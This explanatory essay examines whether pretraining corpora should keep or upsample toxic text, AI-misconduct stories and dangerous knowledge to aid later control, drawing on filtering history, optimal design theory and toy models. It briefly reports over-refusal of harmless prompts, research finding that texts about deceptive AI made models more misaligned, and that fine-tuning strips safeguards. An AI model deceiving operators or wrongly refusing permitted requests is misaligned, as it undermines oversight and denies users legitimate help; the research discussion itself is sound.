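# Should training data deliberately include bad behaviour so that it can later be controlled?

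## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous corpus, most of it copied from the web. The web contains insults, threats, instructions for crimes and stories about machines that turn against their makers, and a model that learns to predict such text can also write it. Most developers therefore remove some of this text before training, which is called filtering. Some researchers think filtering can make bad behaviour harder to control. To detect or reduce a behaviour inside a model, a developer needs the model to represent that behaviour clearly, and these researchers doubt that a model can do so after seeing very few examples. They think the training data should keep some of the bad text, and perhaps contain more of it than the web does.

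Suppose a developer assembling a corpus finds that part of it comes from forums full of racial abuse. This is an ordinary case. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, an early language model, and found at least 40,000 documents from a quarantined Reddit forum and 4,000 from a banned one. An automatic classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in that corpus toxic, which in this field means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

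If the developer deletes the forum pages, the model has fewer insults to imitate, but also fewer examples to learn from if someone wants it to moderate a forum or tell a slur from a news report about a slur. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described this conflict in *Scaling Language Models*, their account of DeepMind's language model Gopher. They pointed out that the same model may be used both to write text and to judge it, so it has to be familiar with toxic text but should not produce any. Within the Gopher family, the abilities to produce and to recognise toxic text rose together.

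### Pretraining, post-training and two tools for looking inside

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Rae and colleagues gave Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?", one continuation was a first-person story about lying awake on a Friday night and another was a string of further questions, much like the text that often follows such a question on web pages.

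Post-training is the later part of training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model towards the preferred kind, often by reinforcement learning. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) compares an assistant's responses to the same request before and after further safety training. The request was for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. The earlier version wrote the email, while the later version declined and explained why.

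The dispute is over whether to include bad data in pretraining, but the benefit that supporters claim appears only after post-training. They accept that a base model trained on forum abuse will be more abusive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained small models on measured amounts of such data, acknowledge this but claim that the abuse becomes easier to remove afterwards.

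To test claims like that, researchers need a way to see what a model represents. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They might run several thousand comments through the model, some toxic and some harmless, and check whether a flat boundary in the space of activations separates the two groups. If the boundary also separates comments that the probe has never seen, the model encodes the distinction in an accessible form, though it may not use that information when it generates text.

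Activation steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. An operator who has found the direction that corresponds to toxicity can subtract it while the model generates a reply. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a form of activation steering that steers only selected attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Li and colleagues chose thirty heads. Stronger steering removes more toxicity, but past some point it also damages the rest of the model's writing.

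### What the developer can do with the forum pages

The simplest option is to filter bad behaviour out of the training data, by removing either whole documents or smaller pieces of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, so a page with one bad passage can stay. In one variant, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaces them.

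The developer can also leave the pages at their natural share. The measured share depends heavily on the classifier, so a figure such as "2% toxic" means little unless the classifier is named. Meta's classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents in Llama 2's training data a toxicity score of one half or more. Gehman and colleagues found 4.3% at the same threshold in GPT-2's training data, but the two teams used different classifiers on different corpora, and Meta averaged its scores over the lines of each document.

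Upsampling raises the share of the forum text above its natural level without marking it as unwanted. This is the most provocative option, and the one that "deliberately include bad behaviour" most naturally describes.

Or the developer can label or rewrite the text before including it. Pretraining on labelled text is called conditional training. Li and colleagues describe one scheme that attaches a numerical score to each post, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and another that adds a sentence stating whether the post is toxic. The operator sets the label to its harmless value when the model is in use. Rewriting suits developers who have little text to spare. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Toxicity of the Commons* with public-domain material, which is much scarcer than web text. Their pipeline keeps the vast majority of the data, and they released prompts for generating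 synthetic text from toxic sources.

A developer who upsamples bad behaviour relies on post-training to find and suppress it, while one who labels it hopes the model will tie the behaviour to the label and confine it there. In an early and discouraging trial of labels, Gehman and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, then gave it harmless prompts preceded by the non-toxic label. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts per prompt fell only from 48% to 44%. Continuing the pretraining on non-toxic text alone instead lowered it to 23%. But the labels appeared only in about 150,000 documents added after the original pretraining, so the trial is weak evidence about labels that are present from the start.

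### Four meanings of control

People who say that bad data improves control can mean different things. The most modest meaning is recognition, where the model, or a probe trained on it, can tell abuse from ordinary speech. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering tends to reduce toxic output but also to weaken this ability and the model's performance on other tasks.

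Steering the behaviour down is more demanding. Steerability covers both how far the behaviour can be increased or reduced after pretraining and how much the change harms other abilities. A measure that ignored this harm would be worthless, because a model that produced only gibberish would count as successfully steered away from insults.

Refusing harmful requests is a different skill, because the user is trying to obtain the behaviour. Researchers usually measure it by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with in a test. They also need to count refusals of harmless requests. Meta tested its assistant on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack", and found that wrongful refusals became more common as it added safety data. Words such as "bomb" sometimes triggered these refusals. Meta had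 filtered its pretraining data only lightly, so exposure to harmful text was not enough for the model to reliably tell which requests are harmful.

The last meaning is resistance to a later attempt to train the behaviour in. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can fine-tune it on examples of their own choosing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of such training or fewer consistently undo the safeguards that earlier researchers designed to withstand it. Exposure to the behaviour during the original training could weaken this resistance, because a clear internal representation that helps the developer suppress the behaviour may also help an attacker revive it.

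### Three kinds of unwanted text

Forum abuse is an example of toxic language, where the harm lies in the words themselves. Most of the experiments are about toxic language, probably because automatic classifiers make it easy to measure.

Accounts of AI misconduct, by contrast, may be polite throughout, whether they are short stories about a computer that deceives its operators or research articles about how such deception could arise. The worry is that a model learns from them what AI systems are like and then behaves accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They found that extra documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that post-training weakened the effect without removing it.

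Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, is a separate case because nobody can give working laboratory instructions without the facts, whereas almost any speaker of a language can produce an insult. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to bad examples in training may help with propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They expect filtering to work for precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents. They offer this as speculation, to reconcile their own success at filtering with less encouraging results on toxic text.

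A finding by Rathi and Radford fits the hypothesis. They note the concern that a model may need to "know" about something to refuse to discuss it, and that several studies of toxic text support this concern. But when they removed medical content from pretraining, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. Control means refusal in both cases, but the results are opposite for the two kinds of text.

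AI misconduct is a propensity, so the hypothesis predicts that some exposure should help, but Tice and colleagues found that extra exposure did harm that persisted after post-training. Their result does not show whether the models also became easier to steer, which is a separate measurement. The four meanings of control and three kinds of text make twelve pairings, and the right policy may differ for each. A developer might reasonably keep some forum abuse so that the model can recognise it, but delete virology protocols so that nobody can restore that knowledge by fine-tuning.

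### How filtering practice developed

Early filters were crude. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel and colleagues built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from a month's worth of web pages. One cleaning rule discarded any page that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without that rule. The word list alone had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents and roughly a fifth of the text. When they grouped a sample of 100,000 discarded documents by topic, only 31% were largely sexual; others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. They also used a statistical model to classify documents by dialect, and found that the rule removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those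 in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Such a filter also misses hateful writing that avoids the listed words. Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists at all.

The Gopher paper, published later in 2021, cites Dodge and colleagues as the reason for avoiding word lists. The Gopher team removed explicit pages with SafeSearch, the filter in Google's search engine, and argued that developers can address many other harms better after pretraining. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, whereas a later fix takes effect quickly. The right behaviour also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid abuse, but a translation system may have to reproduce it accurately. The team described the advantage of later fixes as an empirical claim. If a later fix fails, the problem remains until someone trains a new model.

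Meta went further with Llama 2. It left out some sites with a lot of personal information, then did "no additional filtering". Meta said this would make the models more widely usable, for instance to classify hate speech, and would avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. It also said the chat version could "generalize more effectively during safety tuning with fewer examples", which is an early industry version of the argument for exposure. Meta cites previous research for this last claim and says its own observations agree, but gives no figures. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful output, the largest Llama 2 base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, against 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation, although the smallest model improved. Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals on toxicity.

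Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, so Meta's reasoning was not generally adopted.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statisticians can use optimal design theory, which deals with choosing observations, to prove which examples give the most precise estimate of an unknown quantity. These proofs assume that the analyst knows the model's form in advance, and nobody knows it for a large language model. In toy networks, researchers can inspect every internal direction and vary one factor at a time. These experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, but not whether it matters in full-size models.

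Active learning, in which an algorithm picks which examples get labelled, has long been used in practice to find rare cases. The comparison with pretraining is imperfect because a language model trained on an insult learns to write it, rather than to label it "toxic", as a classifier does.

Controlled pretraining runs come closest to the developer's problem. Researchers train several models that differ only in the corpus, so they can attribute differences in behaviour to the data. Such runs are expensive, so the models are small. Li and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on at most 26 billion tokens, while Tice and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters. The best share of toxic text for models of these sizes may not be the best for a frontier model. Fine-tuning studies are cheap enough to run on much larger models, and they can show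 how far the effects of a few bad examples spread. But they start from a model already trained on web text, including abuse, so they cannot show how the model would have behaved without that text in its pretraining data.

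## Optimal design theory: which observations teach the most

Statisticians have long faced a version of the developer's choice. An experimenter who can take only a fixed number of measurements must decide where to take them, and some settings yield much more information than others. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith worked out some of the first optimal designs, for polynomial curves, in 1918. Optimal design theory can support the case for including bad behaviour in training data, because one measurement at an extreme setting is often as informative as many at ordinary ones. But this advantage depends on conditions that a text corpus may not meet.

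### Fitting a straight line

Suppose a doctor wants to know how strongly a drug lowers blood pressure. She gives each patient a dose x, on a scale where −1 is the lowest permitted dose and 1 the highest, and records the change y. She assumes that y = a + bx plus a random error with variance σ², and she wants to know the slope b. If she fits the line by least squares, which makes the squared gaps between line and data as small as possible, her estimate of the slope has variance

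σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average dose and the sum runs over all patients. The blood pressures do not appear in the formula, so she can work out how precise the trial will be before she treats anybody.

With 100 patients, she gets the smallest variance by giving half of them the lowest dose and half the highest. Every dose is then a distance of 1 from the average, so the sum of squared distances is 100 and the variance is σ²/100. If she spreads the doses evenly from −1 to 1, the average squared distance falls to about one third, and the variance is three times as large. If she keeps to ordinary doses near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum is only 1 and the variance is σ², a hundred times as large as with the two extreme doses. She would need 10,000 patients at these ordinary doses to get the same precision as with 100 at the extremes.

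The table compares the three trials, with all variances as multiples of σ².

| Doses | Slope | Fitted value at x = 0 | Fitted value at x = 1 | Fitted value, average from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Evenly spread | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Clustered near zero | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.34 |

At x = 0 the trials predict equally well. A doctor who tried only ordinary doses and checked her line only on patients given ordinary doses would find little wrong with it. But at the highest dose, the variance of her prediction is about fifty times what it would be if she had tried the two extreme doses instead. Supporters of exposure fear that filtering will similarly produce a model that handles ordinary text well but has learned only roughly how abuse differs from it.

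### The information matrix

Most models have several unknowns, and a design that pins down one may leave another vague. Statisticians collect the precision of all of them in the information matrix. To build it, they describe each setting by a vector f(x) with one entry per unknown. For the straight line this is f(x) = (1, x), because the formula contains a times 1 and b times x. If a share wₖ of the observations goes to the setting xₖ, the information matrix is

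M = Σ wₖ f(xₖ) f(xₖ)ᵀ

where f(xₖ) f(xₖ)ᵀ is the square table of products of the vector's entries. With N observations, the variances and covariances of the estimates are (σ²/N) M⁻¹, so more information means less variance. In the doctor's trials, M has the numbers 1 and m on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where m is the average squared dose: 1 for the two extreme doses, one third for the even spread and 0.01 for the cluster.

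Each observation adds information only in the direction of its own vector. If no vector has a component in some direction, M has no inverse, and the data cannot determine every parameter, however many observations there are. Statisticians call the undetermined parameters unidentifiable. For instance, if every patient receives the same dose, the slope cannot be estimated, however many patients there are.

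To compare designs, an experimenter has to reduce the matrix M to a single number. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys the usual ways of doing this, most of which are named by a letter. D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for all the parameters. The best design under this criterion stays the same if the experimenter changes units. c-optimality minimises the variance of one chosen combination of parameters. This variance is proportional to cᵀM⁻¹c, where the vector c specifies the combination; for example, c = (0, 1) picks out the slope. I-optimality minimises the average variance of the fitted values over a region of interest.

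The two extreme doses are best by all of these criteria, but the size of their advantage depends on the purpose. Suppose the doctor only wants good predictions for ordinary patients, whose doses have a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over those patients, the variance of a prediction is 0.0101σ² if she tested the extreme doses and 0.02σ² if she tested the clustered ones, so the clustered doses' disadvantage shrinks from hundredfold to about twofold. A developer who judges a corpus by how well the model predicts typical web text is applying something like this version of I-optimality, and will see little benefit from extreme examples. The benefit can be very large for a developer who wants to control a particular behaviour, which is closer to c-optimality. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, argues that a model's final purpose should determine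 the criterion.

The best share of observations to take at each point does not depend on the total amount of data. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) relies on the fact that multiplying M by a constant leaves the optimal design unchanged under every standard criterion. More patients would make the doctor's estimate more precise, but she should still assign half of them to each end.

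### How to check that a design is the best

There are infinitely many ways to distribute doses, so the doctor cannot compare her design with each of them. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, found a check that makes this unnecessary for D-optimality. They treated a design as a distribution of effort, in which the shares can be any fractions that add up to one, and defined

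d(x) = f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

which is proportional to the variance of the fitted value at x. For a model with k parameters, they proved that three conditions are equivalent. The design maximises the determinant of M. It minimises the largest value of d(x) over all permitted settings. That largest value is exactly k.

The average of d(x) over a design's own observations always equals k, so the maximum cannot be lower than k. A design whose maximum equals k is therefore the best for the worst-predicted setting, and by the theorem it is also the best for estimating the parameters jointly.

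The doctor can now test a guess by plotting one curve. For the two extreme doses, d(x) = 1 + x², which has a maximum of 2, at both ends. The line has two parameters, so no distribution of doses between −1 and 1 is better. The even spread has d(x) = 1 + 3x², with a maximum of 4, and the cluster has d(x) = 1 + 100x², with a maximum of 101, so both fail the test. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the theorem saves a lot of work, because a design is globally optimal if its curve never rises above the number of parameters.

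A failed check also shows where to observe next. Pronzato describes an algorithm by Fedorov and Wynn that finds the setting where d(x) is largest, shifts some effort there and repeats until the maximum is close to k. Starting from the clustered doses, it would first shift effort to −1 or 1. This makes the advice to seek out extremes more exact, because the algorithm chooses observations where the existing data leave predictions most uncertain. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on training AI models from preferences, also uses the theorem.

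Geometry also explains why the best designs avoid ordinary cases. All the candidate vectors f(x) can be plotted as points in space and enclosed in the smallest possible ellipsoid centred on the origin. *A column generation approach to exact experimental design* (Ahipaşaoğlu, Cipolla and Gondzio, 2025) notes that a D-optimal design takes observations only at points on the surface of this ellipsoid. The paper also mentions using such designs to choose a small, informative subset of a large dataset for training a model, which is close to a developer's problem.

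### Curves and wrong models

The doctor needs more than the two extreme doses if the response to the drug is more complicated than a straight line. If the response is curved, so that y = a + bx + hx², then x² equals 1 at both extremes. A trial of only those doses lets her estimate the sum a + h but not a and h separately, and the determinant of M is zero. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that an optimal design with only as many settings as parameters must give each setting equal weight, which suggests giving one third of the patients each of the doses −1, 0 and 1. For that design d(x) = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²), which equals 3 at the three doses and is lower everywhere between them, so the design is optimal. Adding the middle dose makes the variance of b 1.5 times as large as with the two extremes alone.

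A worse problem arises if the response is curved and the doctor does not know it. With patients at the two ends only, her straight line passes through the average result at each end, whatever happens in the middle, so her data cannot show her that the line is wrong. Suppose the truth is y = x². Apart from noise, she will fit a horizontal line at a height of 1, which is off by 1 at the ordinary dose of zero and has an average squared error of 0.53 over the whole range. With an even spread of doses, she would fit a horizontal line at one third, with an average squared error of 0.09. Testing only the two ends was three times better for estimating the slope, but here it makes the prediction error six times larger, and adding more patients at those two doses will not reduce it.

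Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, studied this trade-off. They divided the error of a fitted curve into variance error, which comes from noise, and bias error, which comes from using a model of the wrong form. They then calculated how widely to spread the observations when an experimenter fits a straight line between −1 and 1 but the truth is quadratic. They measured spread by the root mean square distance from the centre, which is 1 if all the observations are at the two extreme doses and about 0.58 if they are spread evenly. The best spread is 0.58 if all the error is bias, 0.62 if bias and variance contribute equally, and still only 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. Placing all the observations at the extremes is best only when the experimenter is completely confident in the straight line.

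Box and Draper called this conclusion "somewhat remarkable", because almost all earlier work had concentrated on variance. They suggested that an experimenter who had to ignore one source of error might be safer ignoring noise than bias. They also proved, more generally, that when a fitted polynomial has too low a degree, the average bias is smallest if the design's moments (its mean, spread and so on, up to a certain order) match those of an even spread over the region of interest. This favours representative data over extreme data. Their second requirement was that a design should have a good chance of detecting a poor fit. The designs that did well included ones that combined extreme settings with some observations at the centre.

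In a medical example from Pronzato, researchers take eight blood samples over twelve hours to estimate four parameters of a model of how a drug moves through the body. A conventional schedule uses eight different times. The D-optimal schedule takes two samples at each of 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes and gives much more precise estimates. But with only four distinct times for four parameters, the researchers cannot test whether the model is valid. Pronzato warns that this makes optimal design "of very delicate use" for models such as neural networks, whose form does not come from knowledge of the underlying process. For methods that assume no fixed form, precise predictions require observations spread over the whole region.

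The warning applies to training corpora. If a developer added only the most vicious forum posts to otherwise bland text, the training data would cover both ends of the hostility scale but include little sarcasm, insinuation or quoted abuse. This would not matter if hostility in language were linear, but nobody has grounds for assuming it is.

Huan and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with nonlinear models, whose information matrix depends on the unknown parameters. An experimenter therefore needs a rough estimate of the parameters before choosing the best experiment for estimating them. The experimenter can design for a best guess, for the worst case or for an average over plausible values, or redesign the experiment after each batch of results.

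The case for extreme examples can be weaker in logistic regression, a standard method for classifying things into two groups. If the model gives a comment a probability P of being toxic, the comment's contribution to the information matrix includes the factor P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 for a borderline comment and about 0.01 for one that is 99% certain to be toxic. More extreme comments have a larger f(x), but past some point the decrease in P(1 − P) outweighs that gain. A flagrant insult then adds very little information, because the classifier could already have predicted its label.

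### Features that occur together

Extreme examples also teach less if their features always occur together. Suppose a researcher wants to separate the effects of two features of a comment: whether its tone is hostile or friendly, and whether its words are obscene or clean. She codes each feature as −1 or 1, and each value occurs in half the comments. Let r be the correlation between the two. The part of the information matrix that concerns them has 1 on the diagonal and r off it, and inverting it multiplies the variance of each effect by

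1 / (1 − r²)

which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. At r = 0.5 it is 1.3, at r = 0.9 it is 5.3 and at r = 0.95 it is 10.3. Every comment in this example is as extreme as the coding permits, yet at a correlation of 0.95 the researcher needs about ten times as many comments as she would if the features were independent.

A correlation of 0.95 means that the two features differ in only 2.5% of comments, which are either hostile but clean or friendly but obscene. If she raises that share to 10%, the correlation falls to 0.8 and the inflation factor to 2.8. The useful posts to add are therefore contemptuous ones in polite language and affectionate ones full of swearing. Another thousand obscene insults would do much less to separate the two effects. The word list used to filter the C4 corpus made the problem worse by removing friendly swearing along with the abuse.

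Pronzato uses a weighing problem to illustrate how much an experimenter can gain from breaking correlations. Someone has eight objects to weigh on a two-pan balance whose random errors have variance σ². Weighing each object once by itself estimates its weight with variance σ². The person could instead put all eight on the balance every time and vary which pan each one goes in, so that the patterns for any two objects are uncorrelated over eight weighings. Every weighing then contributes to every estimate, and the variance falls to σ²/8. Reaching the same precision one object at a time would take 64 weighings. The gain is smaller if the balance becomes less accurate under a heavier load.

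### A rare group and a common one

The two-group comparison is closer to the question of how much forum abuse to keep. Suppose a corpus has N documents, of which a share p is abusive, and a researcher wants to estimate the difference between the abusive and ordinary documents in the average of some measurement. If the noise has variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is

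σ²/(Np) + σ²/(N(1 − p)) = σ²/(Np(1 − p))

This is smallest when p is one half, where it equals 4σ²/N, so the efficiency of any other share relative to an even split is 4p(1 − p). The table also gives the number of documents needed to match the precision of 1,000 evenly split ones.

| Share of abusive documents | Relative efficiency | Documents needed | Abusive documents among them |
|---|---|---|---|
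| 0.1% | 0.4% | 250,250 | 250 |
| 1% | 4% | 25,253 | 253 |
| 10% | 36% | 2,778 | 278 |
| 50% | 100% | 1,000 | 500 |

Raising the share from 0.1% to 1% makes each document in the corpus about ten times as informative on average, and raising it from 1% to 10% multiplies that by another nine. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies it by less than three, so a developer could get much of the benefit well short of an even split. The efficiency is 0.8% at the 0.2% toxic share that Meta measured in Llama 2's data, and about 16% at the 4.3% share that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's data.

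The last column gives a reason to doubt that upsampling is necessary. A researcher needs roughly 250 abusive documents whether they make up a thousandth of the corpus or a hundredth. Efficiency is low at small shares because the corpus then includes many more ordinary documents, which add almost nothing to this comparison. That is a serious waste if the total is fixed and small, but a pretraining corpus contains those documents anyway, for other reasons. At a share of 0.1%, a corpus of a billion documents would include a million abusive ones. Particular forms of abuse, or particular combinations of features, are more likely to be scarce than abuse in general.

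The even split is also best only when both kinds of document are equally noisy. If abusive documents vary more than ordinary ones, each kind's share should be proportional to its standard deviation, so abusive documents with three times the standard deviation would make up 75% of the total. But a model has to learn thousands of distinctions from one corpus, and half the corpus cannot go to each. Statisticians call the problem of choosing several shares at once mixture design. *The Statistical Compass* describes two general ways to reconcile competing aims. A compound design combines them in one weighted score, while a constrained design makes one a hard requirement and optimises the other.

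### Learning enough to control a system

Control engineers use constrained designs when experiments on a working system do damage. To build a controller for a factory process, they vary the inputs and learn a model of how the process responds. The usual condition for success is persistent excitation, meaning the inputs keep varying enough to provide information about every parameter. Pronzato expresses this condition through the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which measures the information in the least explored direction. This eigenvalue divided by the number of observations must stay above zero as observations accumulate.

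Good control reduces the variation needed to learn how a system responds. A controller that holds a furnace at exactly the right temperature produces a record in which almost nothing changes, so nobody can learn from it how the furnace responds to heat. Pronzato shows that, for one standard type of controller, the ideal control rule makes the information matrix singular, so the data cannot reveal the parameters on which that rule depends. Engineers therefore have to disturb the process on purpose. A perfectly filtered corpus resembles the furnace record because it contains no variation in the behaviour that the developer may later need to control.

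The disturbance need not be large or constant. Pronzato describes a method for finding a system's best operating point in which a regular disturbance of size α leaves the result within a distance of order α² from the optimum, so halving the disturbance cuts that distance to about a quarter. He also says that estimates in linear regression converge on the truth even if the average information in the least explored direction shrinks to zero, as long as the total information in that direction grows somewhat faster than the logarithm of the total in the best explored one. Engineers can therefore make deliberate disturbances steadily rarer and still learn the parameters.

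Engineers designing an experiment to model a process usually limit the power of the test signal and seek the most accurate model they can get within that limit. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) reversed the problem. They started from a factory process whose controller performs poorly and looked for the least disruptive experiment that would let engineers design an adequate new controller. They measured disruption by the experiment's duration, the disturbance to production while the test signal runs, or a combination of the two. The data yield a set of models that contains the true process with a chosen probability, and the new controller must perform adequately on every model in that set. Rojas, Aguero and colleagues (2008) called the approach a new paradigm in experiment design for control.

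Bombois and colleagues proved that if the existing controller is complex enough and engineers can wait long enough, they need no test signal, because the random disturbances of normal operation provide all the information they need. In a simulated example, this took 4,901 measurements, or 5,897 after allowing for errors in the initial estimates of the process. With 500 to 4,500 measurements, a test signal was necessary, and a carefully designed one did a third to a half as much harm as random noise that met the same requirement. These results assume that the true process belongs to the family of models under consideration, which Bombois and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. The safety of the experiment itself is also an unsolved problem. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) shows that prior knowledge of a system can lead to better inputs than persistently exciting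 ones, but leaves any safety limits on the system's behaviour during the experiment to future work.

A developer who followed this approach would decide how much control is enough and then look for the smallest exposure that provides it. The resulting corpus can be very different from the one that maximises precision. In the two-group example, the most precise design is half abusive at any size. But if about 250 abusive documents are enough, they make up 10% of a corpus of 2,500 documents and only 0.1% of a corpus of 250,000. The natural share of abuse in web text may then be sufficient, like the data from normal operation, and the developer would mainly need to avoid filtering out too much of it.

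Even if networks follow the arithmetic of regression, training on examples of abuse differs from the engineers' and doctor's experiments because it changes the language model itself. The engineers' disturbance to production ends when they switch off the test signal, and the doctor's extreme doses do not change how the drug works. The developer therefore has to count any abuse that remains after post-training as a harm of including the examples.

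## Theory and toy models: when a network represents a behaviour separately

A pretraining corpus is enough like the doctor's drug trial that design theory can offer hints about it, but several of the theory's terms mean something different for a language model.

| Drug trial | Pretraining | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor chooses a dose | The developer chooses a document | Fairly well, though a document has many features at once |
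| She observes the patient's response | The document already contains the next token | Badly, because the developer chooses the response too |
| She assumes a straight line | The network forms its own features during training | Badly |
| She estimates a slope | Activations come to differ between abusive and ordinary text | Loosely, because no single weight holds the difference |
| She has 100 patients | The corpus has billions of tokens | Well, but random error almost disappears |
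| She reads off the estimate | The trained model writes text | Badly |

A patient's blood pressure occurs naturally, whereas a developer who adds a forum post to the corpus supplies both the context and its continuation. A model's average prediction error is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a tenth of the documents are abusive, a perfectly trained base model with an empty prompt will start an abusive document a tenth of the time. A polite prompt lowers that chance because most documents that open politely stay polite. After an ambiguous opening, however, the model is more likely to turn abusive than it would be if the corpus contained less abuse.

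The analogy also has a problem with sample size, because even a small share of a corpus is a large sample. Li and colleagues used roughly 20 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 40,000 forum posts of 500 tokens each. With that many posts, the standard error of a difference between abusive and ordinary text is about 0.5% of the standard deviation of a single post. Raising the share to 10% would reduce the standard error to about 0.05%, which is too small an improvement to notice.

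The examples for a probe also don't have to come from pretraining. Li and colleagues fitted their probes after training, on 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Steering needs even fewer examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on most datasets, a steering direction computed from 150 pairs of contrasting examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500 pairs. A stable direction may still steer badly, but not because there were too few examples.

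A scarcity of abusive text in pretraining can therefore matter only if it changes the network so that no simple boundary separates the activations for abusive text from those for ordinary text. The most likely cause is limited capacity, because a network has a fixed number of weights and internal dimensions, and training uses them for whatever reduces prediction error most.

### When repetition is not enough

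In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can fail to learn a small part of its training data no matter how often it sees that part. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models of various sizes on the mixture and had them complete sentences about the invented people.

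A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and it improved steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Sampling error cannot explain this, because 3,000 noiseless repetitions are more than enough to learn a person's birthday.

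Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Storing one more bit of information about a fact reduces the average prediction error in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using the same capacity for general web text also reduces the error, by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold

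f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the error on web text falls with size. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283 and the team measured 1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer. They found a similar trend in three families of published models, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how often facts appear online.

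In another experiment, a larger model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the team discarded a random half, so that the rest appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37%. A developer who can include only a fixed amount of harmful text may face the same choice between showing the model many forms of a behaviour, each too rarely to learn, and showing it fewer forms often enough that it learns them.

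But invented biographies are an extreme case, because knowing one person's employer does not help a model predict another's. Insults have a lot in common, so thousands of different ones can contribute to a general representation of hostility. The threshold for hostility is therefore probably far lower than the threshold for any single biography. A coded slur that only one small community uses is more like an isolated fact.

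Below the threshold, a model may also learn a superficial substitute. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes models that learned to compare pairs of entities. Regardless of how much text about the task the corpus contained, the models went through a phase in which their answers followed how often each name appeared in it. They came to rely on the entities' true values only above a critical density of such text. A model with too few examples of abuse might similarly track swear words, which would mislead anyone trying to steer it away from contempt.

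### Superposition

Capacity also limits how separately a network can store the things it does learn. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as hostility or the French language. Much evidence suggests that networks represent many features as directions in the space of activations. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

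Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an importance, which sets how heavily its reconstruction errors count.

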